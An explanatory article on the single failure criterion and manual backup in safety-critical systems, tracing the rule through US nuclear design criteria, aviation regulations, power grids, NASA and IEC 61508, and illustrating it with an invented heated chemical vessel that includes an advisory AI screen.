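# The single failure criterion and manual backup in safety-critical systems, from reactor protection to AI advisers

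## How a protected system is laid out, and what can fail in it

The single failure criterion is a design rule for safety-critical systems, meaning systems whose failure can kill people or release something dangerous. As Basic and Vrbanic (2015) state in *Assessing Regulatory Requirements and Guidelines for the Single Failure Criterion*, a report for the Canadian nuclear regulator, the system must be able to perform its task despite any single failure. A companion requirement, manual backup, covers the displays, controls, procedures, time and trained people needed to do the same task when the automation is lost or wrong. Much of the vocabulary comes from nuclear regulation, particularly from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that publishes nuclear safety standards, and the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The ideas also apply to aircraft, cars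 and chemical plants.

### A heated vessel

One example, with invented figures, is a closed steel vessel in a chemical works. An electric heater warms the liquid inside to 80 °C, where it reacts to form a product. The reaction also gives off heat, and continues to for hours after the heater is off. Above 120 °C the pressure can burst the vessel.

In normal operation, a control system keeps the temperature near 80 °C by reading one thermometer and adjusting the heater and a circulating pump. A separate protection system has its own three thermometers, each wired to its own logic unit. When two of the three read above 100 °C, the protection system cuts the heater and starts emergency cooling. The emergency cooling has two pumps, A and B, each with its own valve, power supply and water tank, and either pump can remove all the heat alone. An operator sits at a panel with temperature displays,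 alarms, a heater switch and start buttons for the pumps. Some years later, the owner adds a screen with an AI adviser, a machine-learning system that forecasts the temperature and recommends what to do, but the operator still decides and acts.

A safety function is a task that must succeed to prevent or limit an accident. The vessel has two, stopping the heater and removing the remaining heat. Pump A with its valve, supply and tank is one train, and pump B with its own set is another. Each protection thermometer with its logic unit is a channel. Nuclear documents also use "division", which in the IAEA's safety and security glossary means everything that makes up one of the parallel sets, sometimes including several channels.

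ONR's *Safety systems* (2024), a guide for the regulator's inspectors, gives a simple test for telling a safety system from a control system. A safety system plays no part in normal operation, so removing it would not disturb that operation. By this test, the circulating pump is part of the control system and the emergency pumps are part of the safety system.

The operator can be part of the control system or a safety system. If an alarm sounds at 84 °C, within the expected range, and the operator turns the heater down, ONR would count the alarm and operator as part of the control system. If an alarm sounds at 100 °C and the operator starts pump A, the operator is part of a safety system, and the plant's owner has to justify relying on that action. A safety system in this sense includes everything the function needs, from the sensor through the decision to the pump, along with the electricity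 and cooling that the equipment depends on.

The AI adviser is harder to classify. The 2026 draft revision of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* has a class of "safety-related systems", which serve normal operation but can still affect safety. Examples include systems that control a plant in its normal range and indications that might inform human actions. An adviser on a screen fits the second example well, although the draft's list does not mention AI. The wording may still change before the final text, which the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026) says is expected in December 2026.

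### Redundancy, independence and diversity

Redundancy means having more trains or channels than the function needs. The vessel needs one emergency pump and has two. Two high readings trigger protection, and the vessel has three thermometers, so a single faulty channel can neither block the emergency cooling nor start it needlessly.

The second pump is useful only if it survives whatever stopped the first. The IAEA's *Protecting against Common Cause Failures in Digital I&C Systems* (2009), a technical report on instrumentation and control, splits this requirement, called independence, into two conditions. First, a system must remain able to perform its function whatever another system does or fails to do. Pumps A and B would not meet this condition if both drew power from one switchboard. Second, a system must remain able to perform its function under the effects of the event it is there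 to handle. The pumps would not meet this condition if they stood in a pit that fills with hot liquid whenever the vessel leaks.

If pump A bursts and sprays water over pump B's motor, causing it to fail, the loss of both pumps counts as a single failure, because the IAEA's definition includes every failure that results from the first. A designer therefore cannot show that the criterion is met just by counting the pumps on a drawing.

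Sharing parts between the control and protection systems is particularly risky because one fault can both start an accident and disable the defence against it. Suppose that, to save money, the owner lets the protection system use the control system's thermometer, and the thermometer sticks at 75 °C. Because the reading is low, the controller adds heat and the protection system does nothing. ONR tells its inspectors to allow no credit for a safety system in that position unless the plant's owner can show that the shared parts cannot prejudice its operation.

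Diversity means using different designs, principles or teams to perform the same function. A vessel with trips on both high pressure and high temperature has what the IAEA's glossary calls functional diversity. Replacing one electric pump with a diesel pump from another maker would add diversity of equipment. Designers accept the extra expense because of the kinds of fault each measure can catch.

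### Random faults, systematic faults and hidden faults

A random fault comes from the ageing of a particular piece of hardware, and nobody can predict when it will happen. For example, pump A may seize because its bearing wears out, while pump B, of the same age and model, runs for another four years.

A systematic fault is a mistake in the specification, design, manufacture or maintenance of an item, and every copy contains it. Suppose the three logic units run the same program, which discards any reading that jumps by more than five degrees in a second because the programmer assumed such a jump must be electrical noise. The program works perfectly through years of slow heating. Then the reaction runs away, the temperature rises faster than that limit, and all three channels discard the true readings together. Software does not wear out, as the IAEA report points out. Its faults lie dormant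 until a particular trigger occurs, and that trigger causes the failure every time. Testing finds such a fault only if the tests happen to include the sequence of signals that triggers it.

According to ONR's guide, redundancy defends against random faults but not systematic ones, while diversity defends against both. A third identical pump would help against worn bearings, but a third copy of the flawed program gave the vessel no added protection. Engineers call the loss of several redundant parts from one shared cause a common-cause failure.

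Faults also differ in how easily they are noticed. The circulating pump runs all day, so its failure shows at once. Emergency pump B stands idle, so a jammed starter switch may go unnoticed for months, until somebody tests the pump or the vessel needs it. ONR classifies faults as safe or dangerous and as revealed or unrevealed, and treats dangerous, unrevealed faults as the greatest threat. If pump B has been dead since January and pump A fails in June, the operators notice only one failure, but both pumps are out of service. Periodic testing shortens the time a fault can go unnoticed, so redundancy depends on regular maintenance.

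### Systems that can stop and systems that must keep going

A fail-safe system goes to a safe state when it fails. The vessel's heater is easy to build this way. An electromagnet holds the heater's switch closed against a spring. If the power fails or a wire breaks, the spring opens the switch and the heater goes off.

A failure is "safe" only with respect to a particular hazard. ONR's guide gives the example of a seat belt buckle, which is designed so that its most likely failures leave it locked. This protects the wearer in a collision but can trap them if a fire follows. The guide also says that making every failure safe is very difficult, and that designers can normally do so only for the most likely failures and for loss of power or other services. Needless stops also carry risk, because each one requires another restart, which may be the more dangerous part of operation. After enough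 false trips, staff also stop believing that a trip signals real trouble.

Emergency cooling cannot rely on a spring to put it in a safe state, because its pumps must run to remove heat and a stopped pump is dangerous. It has to be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working after a part of it has failed. Designers usually provide a second train that takes over when the first fails.

People outside the nuclear field use these terms loosely. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found that recent publications on automated driving widely used "fail-operational" and "fail-safe" without defining them, as did most automotive safety standards. Their taxonomy adds the regime "fail-degraded" and is based on an explicit definition of the safe state.

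What a protection system must do depends on the safe state available. A machine tool can be made safe by cutting the power and braking the spindle, because its own drive is the source of the danger. An aircraft in flight has no safe state until it lands, so its controls must keep working through every failure that the designers allow for. A nuclear reactor falls between the two. Its chain reaction can stop within seconds, but the radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat, known as decay heat, which can damage the fuel if it is not cooled. ONR's *Glossary of terms* (2026) defines a stable, safe state as one in which the chain reaction has stopped, adequate heat removal is ensured and any continuing releases are limited. Somebody or something must therefore keep removing heat for the reactor to stay safe. The vessel is similar, since its reaction continues after the heater is switched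 off.

The type of backup a system needs depends on its safe state. A red stop button is enough for the machine tool, because the person who presses it doesn't have to diagnose the fault, needs little training, and has nothing more to do once the spindle has stopped. The vessel needs an operator who can start a pump, confirm that water is flowing, notice if it stops, and keep this up for hours, with enough electricity and water to last. A stop button alone would give that operator no way to keep the water flowing. ONR's draft principles require essential services such as power and water to last until the safety function is complete or other supplies can take over.

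### Assumed failures and estimated probabilities

There are two ways to argue that the vessel has enough protection. A deterministic argument assumes a failure, without considering how likely it is, and shows that the design can handle it. For example, if pump A does not start, pump B does, and the liquid stays below 120 °C. The single failure criterion is a rule of this type.

A probabilistic argument estimates how often things go wrong. Suppose the vessel needs emergency cooling once in ten years and each of its two pumps fails to start one time in a hundred. Multiplying the pumps' failure probabilities gives one joint failure in 10,000 demands, so the vessel loses its emergency cooling about once in 100,000 years. This multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent.

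The deterministic single failure criterion and a probabilistic calculation can lead to opposite conclusions about the same design. Two pumps that each fail one time in five meet the criterion, but even if their failures are fully independent, cooling is lost on one demand in 25. A single pump that fails one time in 10,000 violates the criterion, yet loses cooling 400 times less often than the pair. The criterion protects against overestimates of a pump's reliability, and the calculation identifies designs that meet the criterion with unreliable equipment.

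In practice regulators ask for both. ONR calls them essential and complementary, and its guide sets out the design it expects according to how often the safety systems for a fault may fail. If the limit is one failure in 100 to 10,000 demands, ONR expects at least two redundant means of performing the function and compliance with the single failure criterion. If the limit is one failure in 10,000 to a million demands, it also expects the redundant means to be diverse. Beyond a million, it advises designing the plant so that it doesn't depend on such a figure, because the figure is hard to demonstrate.

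### One threshold on a longer path

The single failure criterion requires that the full safety function remain after any one failure. Graceful degradation means that a system loses performance in planned steps, from full service through reduced modes to a safe stop. A design can have either property without the other. If the vessel has two half-size emergency pumps, losing one leaves half the cooling. This decline is gradual, but the design fails the criterion if the vessel needs more than half. Two full-size pumps meet the criterion, but the second pump failure takes cooling from full to none.

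A planned path for the vessel might look like this:

| Lost | Still working | How the vessel runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Full heat under automatic control |
| AI adviser | Control, protection, both trains, panel | Full heat; the operator judges trends from the panel |
| Control system | Protection, both trains, panel | Reduced heat; the operator sets the heater and circulating pump by hand |
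| Train A | Control, protection, train B, panel | Full heat for a fixed repair time, then shutdown |
| Control system and train A | Protection, train B, panel | Heater off; the remaining pumps carry heat away until the liquid is cold |

With train A lost, the vessel is still safe, but it no longer tolerates a single failure, because the next one could leave it with no emergency cooling. Under ONR's draft, a plant should tolerate a single failure in every configuration that the rules permit, so an owner who wants to repair pumps while the vessel runs may need a third train, or else a strict time limit and a justification for it. Reactor operators work with written limits of this kind. Under IAEA guidance that Basic and Vrbanic reproduce, the limits should specify the minimum equipment for each mode of operation, the steps to take when the plant falls short of it, such as reducing power or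 shutting down, and the time allowed for those steps.

In the third row, the operator manually takes over the control system's work. Protection stays automatic, so the 100 °C trip still guards against a mistake at the heater switch. Manual operation is possible only if the panel's displays and switches work without the control system, so the independence condition applies to the operator's tools too. ONR's draft gives people a later and narrower role in emergency cooling. Under the draft, power reactors should need no human action to deliver a critical safety function for about 30 minutes after a fault, unless the owner justifies an exception. The design should let operators start a safety system but not cancel its correct actions.

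## Where the rule came from in nuclear power, aviation and other fields

Most of the requirements in the vessel example have counterparts in the *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, a 1971 regulation from the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The AEC spent more than five years on these criteria, and the meaning of the single failure criterion changed from one draft to the next. Civil aviation has a similar rule for aircraft systems. Power grids, crewed spacecraft and industrial plants have their own versions, which differ in what they assume will fail and what must keep working afterwards.

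### Existing practice becomes a draft

The AEC was legally required to both promote and regulate nuclear power. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), a history of the agency's regulatory work, describes an unexpected boom in the nuclear industry in the 1960s. In January 1965 the AEC appointed a seven-member Regulatory Review Panel, which looked for ways to streamline licensing. One of the panel's main recommendations was a set of design criteria for companies to use when applying for permission to build a reactor.

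Staff at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had already begun writing such criteria, and the agency released 27 of them for comment on 22 November 1965. The staff's *Proposed Amendment to 10 CFR 50* (1967), which introduced the next draft, described the 1965 text as largely a statement of principles that reviewers already used to judge applications. In the public notice for the 1967 draft, the AEC also assured applicants that the criteria added no new requirements. The AEC therefore presented the single failure criterion as accumulated engineering judgement, most of it from water-cooled reactors.

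Twenty-two groups and individuals commented on the 1965 draft, including reactor manufacturers, national laboratories and the governor of New Jersey. None opposed having criteria, but some wanted only objectives and others wanted more detail. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which reviewed the drafts for the AEC, worried that readers might take the list as complete. In *Comments on February 6, 1967 Draft of "General Design Criteria"*, its chairman, Palladino, urged the AEC to keep a sentence from 1965 warning that unusual sites and new types of reactor would need additional criteria. The AEC kept a similar warning when it published the new draft, now with 70 criteria, in July 1967.

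Neither draft was binding, but both influenced plants. Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant's *Conformance to AEC Proposed General Design Criteria*, an appendix to the safety report for three reactors in Alabama, records that Units 1 and 2 were compared with the 27 criteria during licensing, and Unit 3 with the 70. The owner later checked all three units against the 70 and concluded that they met the intent of those criteria. It limited its claim to intent because it was relying on its own interpretation of a draft that the AEC could still change.

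### What the 1967 draft required

The central rule, in Criterion 20, is that a protection system must not lose its function through any single failure or through the removal of any one component or channel from service. Each protection function needs at least two channels. Where two instruments of the same kind cannot be truly independent, the designer must use instruments that work on different principles.

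The reference to removal from service covers maintenance. A technician who takes a thermometer away to calibrate it disables that channel, just as a broken wire would. The draft requires the system to survive a failure or a removal, but not both at once. If thermometer 1 of the heated vessel is on the workbench, thermometers 2 and 3 can still start the emergency cooling when both read high, so the vessel meets criterion 20. But if thermometer 2 then fails, nothing starts the cooling.

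Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant claimed more than the draft required. According to its appendix, staff could test or remove active parts of the protection system while the reactor ran, and the system would still work after a further single failure. The system had two channels, each with its own redundancy. A failed input tripped its channel, and a trip in the other channel would then shut down the reactor. This design also met criterion 26, under which a protection system should go to a safe state, or another state that the designer can justify, if it loses power or is exposed to extreme heat, fire or water.

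Criterion 21 counts multiple failures from one event as a single failure, so the loss of both of the vessel's pumps to one burst casing counts as one failure. Criterion 23 adds that conditions redundant channels are exposed to together, such as steam from an accident, must not cause the loss of the protection function.

Criterion 22 separates protection from control but allows them to share parts. If a shared part fails, the remaining equipment must still meet every protection requirement. Suppose the vessel's control system uses protection thermometer 1, and the thermometer sticks at a low value. The controller overheats the vessel when the protection system has already lost a channel. Thermometers 2 and 3 must tolerate another single failure, but they cannot if the logic needs two high readings to trigger the cooling. The owner could add a fourth thermometer, or let one high reading from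 the remaining two trigger the cooling and accept more false trips.

Criterion 14 requires the systems that protect the reactor core to act automatically. Criterion 41 extends the single failure rule to "engineered safety features", the AEC's term for equipment that limits an accident once it has started, such as emergency core cooling. Unlike criterion 20, which covers any component, criterion 41 covers only a single active component, broadly one that has to move or change state, such as a pump or valve. It does not require the designer to assume that passive components, such as pipes and tanks, fail.

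The draft also treats control rods, which stop the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons, as a special case. Criterion 29 requires a shutdown margin greater than the effect of the most effective rod when it is fully withdrawn. The designer therefore assumes that this rod sticks outside the core and that the others must stop the reaction without it. Some rods are more effective than others, so a calculation that left out an average rod could overstate the margin.

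### What changed before adoption

The AEC adopted the final version, with 55 criteria, in February 1971. It had offered the 1967 draft as guidance for all types of power reactor. The 1971 text set minimum requirements for water-cooled plants like those the AEC had already licensed, and served as guidance for other types.

Some of the reasoning behind the changes survives in an undated staff redraft from after December 1968. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's regulatory work, later released it in a *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) / Privacy Act (PA) Request*. The release includes the redraft's 56 criteria and the staff's answers to the more significant comments from 21 organisations and individuals.

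Industry had asked for definitions of crucial terms, and the final text defines a single failure as an occurrence that leaves a component unable to perform its intended safety functions. Multiple failures from one occurrence count as a single failure. A fluid or electrical system meets the criterion if it can still perform its safety functions after any one component fails, whether active or passive, assuming all components of the other type work.

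The 1967 rule on engineered safety features would have allowed a layout that the 1971 definition might not. Suppose that both of the vessel's emergency pumps deliver water through the same final length of pipe. If pump A fails, pump B still works, so the vessel tolerates the failure of a single active component. But a break in the shared pipe, which is a passive failure, stops the water from both pumps. The design would therefore fail under the 1971 definition, except that a footnote leaves this uncertain. Under the footnote, designers should assume passive failures in electrical systems, but the conditions for assuming them in fluid systems were still "under development".

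The staff redraft would have let a designer ignore the failure of a passive part in a mechanical system if they justified the design on some other basis, such as unusually high quality, low stress, ease of inspection or short-term use. The Atomic Energy Commission removed that exemption from the final text without replacing it with a settled rule.

The maintenance requirement became stricter in the 1971 text. Under criterion 21, taking a channel out of service must not reduce the system below its required minimum redundancy, unless the owner can demonstrate acceptable reliability in another way. The vessel with thermometer 1 on the workbench met the 1967 version because the trip still worked. It would not meet the 1971 version without further justification, because the logic needs both remaining thermometers, which leaves no redundancy.

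The requirement for emergency core cooling became less demanding in one respect. The 1967 draft required at least two separate systems, each able to cool the core and preferably of different designs. Commenters argued that two independent systems were unnecessary, and the staff agreed to one system with enough redundancy. The final criterion 35 also omits the preference for different designs, so a plant could meet it with two identical pumps, even though a design mistake in one would also be in the other.

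The AEC tightened one requirement for stopping the chain reaction and relaxed another. The 1967 draft called for two independent systems, "preferably of different principles". The 1971 text required different principles, but only one of the systems now had to shut the reactor down quickly. Browns Ferry had control rods for normal and fast shutdown, and a separate system that could inject a neutron-absorbing liquid if the rods failed.

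The requirements for electrical power also changed. The 1967 draft applied the single failure rule to both the plant's own power system and its connection to the public grid. Commenters called this impractical for the grid, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's released papers show that the staff agreed. The staff rejected a request to drop every reference to grid power, because they considered grid power necessary for safety. The final Criterion 17 requires the on-site supply to tolerate a single failure. For the grid, it requires two physically independent transmission lines, which may run along the same strip of land but must be designed so that they are unlikely to fail together.

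The final cooling criteria treat the loss of a power source as separate from the single failure. Emergency core cooling has to work on the plant's own supply when the grid is unavailable, and on the grid when the plant's own supply is unavailable, in each case despite a further single failure. The same condition applies to removing decay heat, cooling and cleaning the containment building's atmosphere, and supplying cooling water. A comparable rule for the vessel would require the design to cope with losing both the public electricity supply and pump A during the same overheating accident. A designer who treated the power cut as the single failure would be applying a weaker rule.

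In several of these changes, the AEC, which had a duty to promote the industry, gave it what it had asked for. But the AEC also influenced the industry. Reactor manufacturers first wanted the agency to delete a criterion on brittle fracture in the reactor's pressure-containing parts. After discussing revised wording with the staff, they recommended keeping it in a less specific form.

### What the 1971 text left open

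The AEC listed four subjects on which it was not yet ready to put requirements in the regulation. They included the failure of passive components in fluid systems, how much redundancy and diversity those systems should have, and which sizes and positions of pipe break designers should assume.

The remaining subject was the possibility of "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" in the protection and shutdown systems. The flawed program in the vessel's three logic units would cause a failure of this type. The final version of criterion 22 requires designers to use diversity in the protection system "to the extent practical". But the AEC had not worked out how much diversity was enough, or how a designer could show that the remaining risk was acceptable.

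The AEC stated that applicants still had to consider these matters for their own plants, even though the criteria did not cover them. It expected to add requirements as it developed them. The criteria remain part of US law as *Appendix A to Part 50*, and a copy of the regulations checked in August 2026 still lists "Single Failure" among the definitions.

### The operator's place in the criteria

The same documents contain early requirements for manual backup. Criterion 11 of the 1967 draft required a control room from which operators could keep the plant safe, and enough radiation protection for them to reach equipment during an accident. It also required that they be able to shut the reactor down and keep it safe if a fire or another event made the control room inaccessible.

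Commenters feared that this meant building a second control room. One manufacturer, supported by several utilities, put the industry's case to the staff, who rewrote the criterion to require only one control room. Instead of a second, the final criterion 19 requires equipment elsewhere in the plant that can promptly bring the reactor to "hot shutdown", when the chain reaction has stopped but the coolant is still hot, including the instruments and controls to hold it there. It must also be possible to bring the reactor to cold shutdown later, using suitable procedures.

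The AEC also changed the instrument requirements in a way that was important for anyone who has to take over by hand. The 1967 draft required instruments to monitor the plant's variables and keep them within their operating ranges. Criterion 13 of the 1971 text also requires monitoring over the range expected in accidents. If the vessel's panel thermometer stopped at 110 °C, it would be adequate for normal running, but an operator could not use it to tell whether the emergency cooling was keeping the liquid below 120 °C.

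### The aviation rule

The corresponding US rule for large aircraft is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revised it, and the revision took effect on 26 September 2024. *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the FAA notice announcing the revision, dates the section's earlier safety criteria to April 1970, ten months before the AEC adopted its own criteria.

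Under the aviation rule, a catastrophic failure condition, broadly one that would kill people on board and usually destroy the aircraft, must be extremely improbable and must not result from a single failure. Engineers conventionally take "extremely improbable" to mean about one occurrence in a billion flight hours. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on section 25.1309, calls the second condition the "no-single-failure requirement". Section 25.1709, the companion rule for aircraft wiring, sets the same two conditions.

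This rule combines the deterministic and probabilistic arguments, so it excludes both a design that depends on one very reliable part and a design with two unreliable ones.

The AEC's cooling criteria assume that an accident has already begun, then add a failure in the equipment that responds to it. The aviation rule, Section 25.1309, instead starts with a failure and traces its effect on the aircraft. Aircraft engineers cannot rely on a separate protection system that stops the flight, because the systems that fly the aircraft also keep it safe.

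#### Hidden failures

The FAA intended the 2024 revision to make safety assessments more consistent across an aircraft's systems and to reduce the danger from unnoticed failures. An aircraft may meet the no-single-failure requirement when it leaves the factory, but if a backup valve later sticks without anyone noticing, one more failure may be enough to cause a crash. The agency acknowledged that its earlier regulations did not prevent it from certifying a design with this weakness.

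The revised rule requires manufacturers to limit the likelihood of a catastrophe from two failures when either one could remain hidden for more than one flight, though it does not ban such pairs. Manufacturers must also list in the aircraft's airworthiness limitations the maintenance tasks that their safety assessments show to be necessary. Before the revision, many manufacturers' inspections for hidden failures were a matter of industry practice.

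The AEC approached the same problem through testing. Its 1967 draft required a way to test protection systems while the reactor was running, to show that no failure or loss of redundancy had occurred. The 1971 text kept this requirement and added that staff should be able to test the channels independently. A test of the whole system could succeed even if one channel had failed, because the others would still work.

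The FAA took more than three decades to revise its rule. It gave the first of the relevant working groups its task in 1992, but the groups disagreed about how to limit hidden failures. A later group recommended a common approach in 2010. The European regulator adopted it in 2020, and the FAA published its own version in 2024. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress had also passed a law instructing the FAA to make manufacturers document certain failures and pilots' response times more clearly, and the FAA's new guidance followed that instruction.

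#### Structural parts and exceptions

Aviation is stricter than the 1971 nuclear text about some parts that do not move. In its guidance, the FAA applies the no-single-failure requirement to most structural elements within aircraft systems. Showing that such an element tolerates fatigue and damage does not rule out its failure, because it may break for other reasons. Exceptions include the main structural elements of the landing gear and control surfaces.

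The single failure rule has other exceptions. Under a separate rule, a single brake failure may increase the aircraft's stopping distance to at most double. Jammed flight controls also have their own rule. For escape slides and emergency lighting, the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests, because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate a useful probability.

Engines that burst and throw out fragments also come under separate rules, because redundancy only helps if the failed part stops working without doing other harm. A second engine can replace the lost thrust, but it cannot stop fragments from cutting through the fuselage.

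### Power grids, spacecraft and industrial plants

Power engineers call their version of the rule N-1. A grid with N major elements must keep operating within its limits after losing any one line, transformer or generator. Suppose two lines supply a town and each can safely carry 100 megawatts. The operator can plan to deliver only 100 megawatts, even though the lines could carry 200 together. If the town draws 150 and one line fails, the other becomes overloaded and may disconnect too. A local fault can grow into a large blackout in this way.

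A grid's spare capacity is in constant use, unlike the vessel's second emergency pump, so losing one element immediately changes the flow through the others. The operator then has to adjust generation and power flows so that the grid can survive the next loss. Planners may also count the loss of two circuits on the same towers as a single loss, for the same reason that the AEC counted multiple failures from one event as one.

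NASA, the US space agency, bases the number of failures a system must tolerate on how severe the result would be. Its safety requirements for space shuttle payloads allowed no single failure or operator error to create a critical hazard, such as a minor injury or damage to equipment. They allowed no combination of two failures or operator errors to create a catastrophic hazard, such as a death or the loss of the vehicle. NASA therefore counted operator errors as well as failures, whereas the AEC's definition of a single failure covers only components.

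Spacecraft engineers also use the phrase "fail-operational, fail-safe", which means that the system continues its mission after a first failure and can still bring the crew home after a second. Some parts, such as a spacecraft's main structure, are impractical to duplicate, so NASA relied on wide design margins, testing and inspection for them. This resembles the exemption for high-quality passive parts that the AEC's staff proposed and then withdrew.

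The international standard IEC 61508, which covers industrial safety systems that use electrical or electronic equipment, expresses the idea as a number called the hardware fault tolerance. If the number is N, N + 1 faults could defeat the safety function. The vessel's three thermometers have a hardware fault tolerance of one because the logic needs only two of them. Its pair of emergency pumps also has a tolerance of one, while a single thermometer has a tolerance of zero.

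The hardware fault tolerance that IEC 61508 requires rises with the risk reduction the safety function has to provide. It can be lower for equipment whose faults are mostly safe or show up in automatic tests, so a single channel may be acceptable for a less demanding function. Because the requirement covers only hardware, the vessel's three logic units keep their tolerance of one even though they all run the same flawed program. The standard addresses such mistakes through separate requirements on how engineers develop the system.

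| Field | What the designer or operator assumes will fail | What must survive |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors, 1971 criteria | One component and everything that fails as a result, in addition to the accident; the position on passive parts of fluid systems is unsettled | The full safety function, on either the plant's own power or grid power |
| Large aircraft, section 25.1309 | Any one part of a system, with exceptions; also certain pairs of failures in which one may be hidden | The aircraft and the people on board, though some functions may be lost |
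| Power grids, N-1 | One line, transformer or generator; sometimes two circuits on the same towers | Operation within limits, with no spreading blackout |
| NASA shuttle payloads | One failure or operator error for a critical hazard; two for a catastrophic one | The crew and vehicle, though the payload may stop working |
| Industrial safety systems, IEC 61508 | A number of hardware faults, from zero upwards, that depends on the risk reduction required | The particular safety function |

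## How a single failure analysis is done

To show that a plant meets the single failure criterion, a designer must analyze one accident and one failed component at a time. Requirement 25 of the IAEA's reactor design standard, SSR-2/1, calls for this analysis. Basic and Vrbanic quote it as requiring the designer to apply the criterion to each "safety group", which the IAEA's glossary defines as all the equipment that has to act after a particular initiating event.

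For electrical power, instruments and controls, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' *Standard Application of the Single-Failure Criterion to Nuclear Power Generating Station Safety* (1994), usually called IEEE 379, interprets the criterion and gives an acceptable method of analysis. Other documents specify which systems must comply. IEEE lists the 2014 edition as inactive because it went ten years without a revision, and lists a 2024 guide, numbered 379.1, as active. The American Nuclear Society published a counterpart for pipes, pumps and valves, *Single failure criteria for light water reactor safety-related fluid systems* (1981), which excludes structural supports and common-mode failures.

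### The steps, applied to the vessel

The analyst works in this order:

1. Choose an initiating event, such as a burst pipe or a control fault.
2. List the equipment that must respond to it.
3. Assume every failure that the event itself causes, and every failure that could already be present without any test revealing it.
4. Fail one component, along with everything that fails as a result.
5. Check that the safety function still succeeds within its limits.
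6. Restore that component and repeat for the next, until the list is finished. Then move to the next event.

The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA), which harmonises safety requirements among its members, also requires the analyst to assume the worst single failure at the least favourable moment and in the least favourable configuration.

For the heated vessel, suppose the event is a short circuit in the heater's control cabinet that leaves the heater on full power. The equipment list includes the three protection thermometers with their logic units, the switch that cuts the heater, and both emergency pumps with their valves, power supplies and tanks. The short circuit starts a small fire, and the cable from thermometer 1 runs through the cabinet, so the analyst assumes that thermometer 1 gives a false low reading. This loss is part of the event and does not count as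 the single failure.

Suppose also that each tank has a float valve to refill it from the water main, and that no routine test exercises these valves. The analyst assumes that neither works, so the water already in the tanks has to be enough. Only then does the analyst start failing components:

| Component that fails | What follows | Does the function survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Pump A does not start | Pump B removes the heat | Yes |
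| Pump B loses its power supply | Pump A removes the heat | Yes |
| Thermometer 2 sticks at a low reading | Only thermometer 3 reads high, and the logic needs two | No |
| The heater switch's contacts weld together | The electromagnet releases, but the heater stays on | No |

The vessel fails the criterion twice despite its spare pumps and thermometers. Moving the cable out of the cabinet fixes the thermometer problem, because all three channels then survive the fire. The heater needs a second switch in series with the existing one, whose spring may not be strong enough to pull welded contacts apart.

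Engineers call a table of this kind a failure modes and effects analysis. Its value depends on whether the analyst thought of the right failures. *Deficiencies in Failure Modes and Effects Analyses for Instrumentation and Control Systems* (1997), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) notice to reactor owners, warned that the original analyses of some safety systems had missed single failures that defeated the systems' redundancy.

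The worst failure also depends on which limit is being checked. For overheating, the analyst would assume that one of the vessel's pumps fails. For cold water cracking the hot steel, the worst failure may be a valve that opens too far while both pumps run. IAEA guidance similarly warns that an assumption that is cautious for one system can be incautious for another.

### Active parts, passive parts and check valves

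The 1971 US criteria left open when a designer should assume that a passive part of a fluid system fails. NRC staff developed a working practice, which they described in a 1977 paper. *Application of the Single Failure Criterion to NuScale Power LLC's Inadvertent Actuation* (Doane, 2019), a paper from the NRC's executive director to its commissioners, summarises this practice. An active failure occurs when a component that relies on mechanical movement does not complete its task on demand, or moves when it should not. A passive failure is a breach in a pipe or other pressure boundary, or a mechanical fault that impairs the flow. For the first stage of emergency core cooling, the staff assume the most damaging active failure. For the long-term stage, when pumps recirculate the water, they assume either an active or a passive failure.

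Under the IAEA's Requirement 25, the design must allow for the failure of a passive component unless the designer's analysis shows with high confidence that the failure is very unlikely and that the initiating event would not affect the component. WENRA allows a similar exception.

The European Utility Requirements (EUR) are a specification that large European electricity companies wrote for new reactors. Revision D, from 2012, does not treat a leak in a fluid system as credible during the first 24 hours after the event. It also lets the designer leave the failure of a high-quality passive component out of the analysis, but the designer must justify this, taking into account how long the plant needs the component. Suppose the vessel's two emergency pumps share a final length of pipe, and the reaction dies down within ten hours. An owner following the EUR could disregard a leak in that pipe.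 Under the IAEA's rule, the owner would first have to show that the pipe was very unlikely to fail.

Check valves are difficult to classify. A check valve lets water through in only one direction. Forward flow pushes a flap open and reverse flow pushes it shut, without a motor or signal. The flap has to move, so its failure looks active, but the 1977 paper gives a simple check valve's failure to move as an example of a passive failure. Doane acknowledges the apparent conflict and explains that the staff had judged such a failure too unlikely to be credible.

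In 1994 the NRC changed how it treats check valves in reactors whose cooling relies on weak natural forces instead of pumps. The valves matter more in these designs, there is less force to move them, and experience suggested that they were less reliable than engineers had expected. Designers must now treat them as active unless test or operating data show that they are as reliable as a passive part. The EUR similarly require designers to assume the failure of a check valve that has to change position, unless evidence shows that this is too cautious. Whether a check valve counts as passive therefore depends partly on its reliability, although the word appears to describe how a component works.

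### Unwanted actions and operator errors

A component can also cause harm by acting when it should not. Requirement 25 counts such a spurious action as a mode of failure. Suppose the shared pipe from the vessel's two pumps has a motor-driven valve that is normally open. No accident requires the valve to move, so an analyst who considers only failures to act would overlook it. But an electrical fault that closes the valve would block the flow from both pumps.

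The designer could remove the valve or give each pump its own pipe. The NRC has also accepted disconnecting the valve's electric power, which is cheaper and keeps a stray signal from moving the valve, but operators can then no longer move it from the control room. The plant's operating limits must list each valve disconnected this way and its required position.

Operators can also close a valve by mistake, and rules differ on whether that counts as a single failure. Revision D of the EUR states that single operator errors "shall not be considered as a single failure". The analyst must therefore consider an electrical fault that closes the vessel's shared valve, but need not consider an operator who closes it with the wrong switch, even though the physical result is the same. The analysis also need not cover an operator who misreads the panel and stops a healthy pump, or who starts the right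 pump too late. A plant can therefore pass even if one mistaken action would defeat both of its trains.

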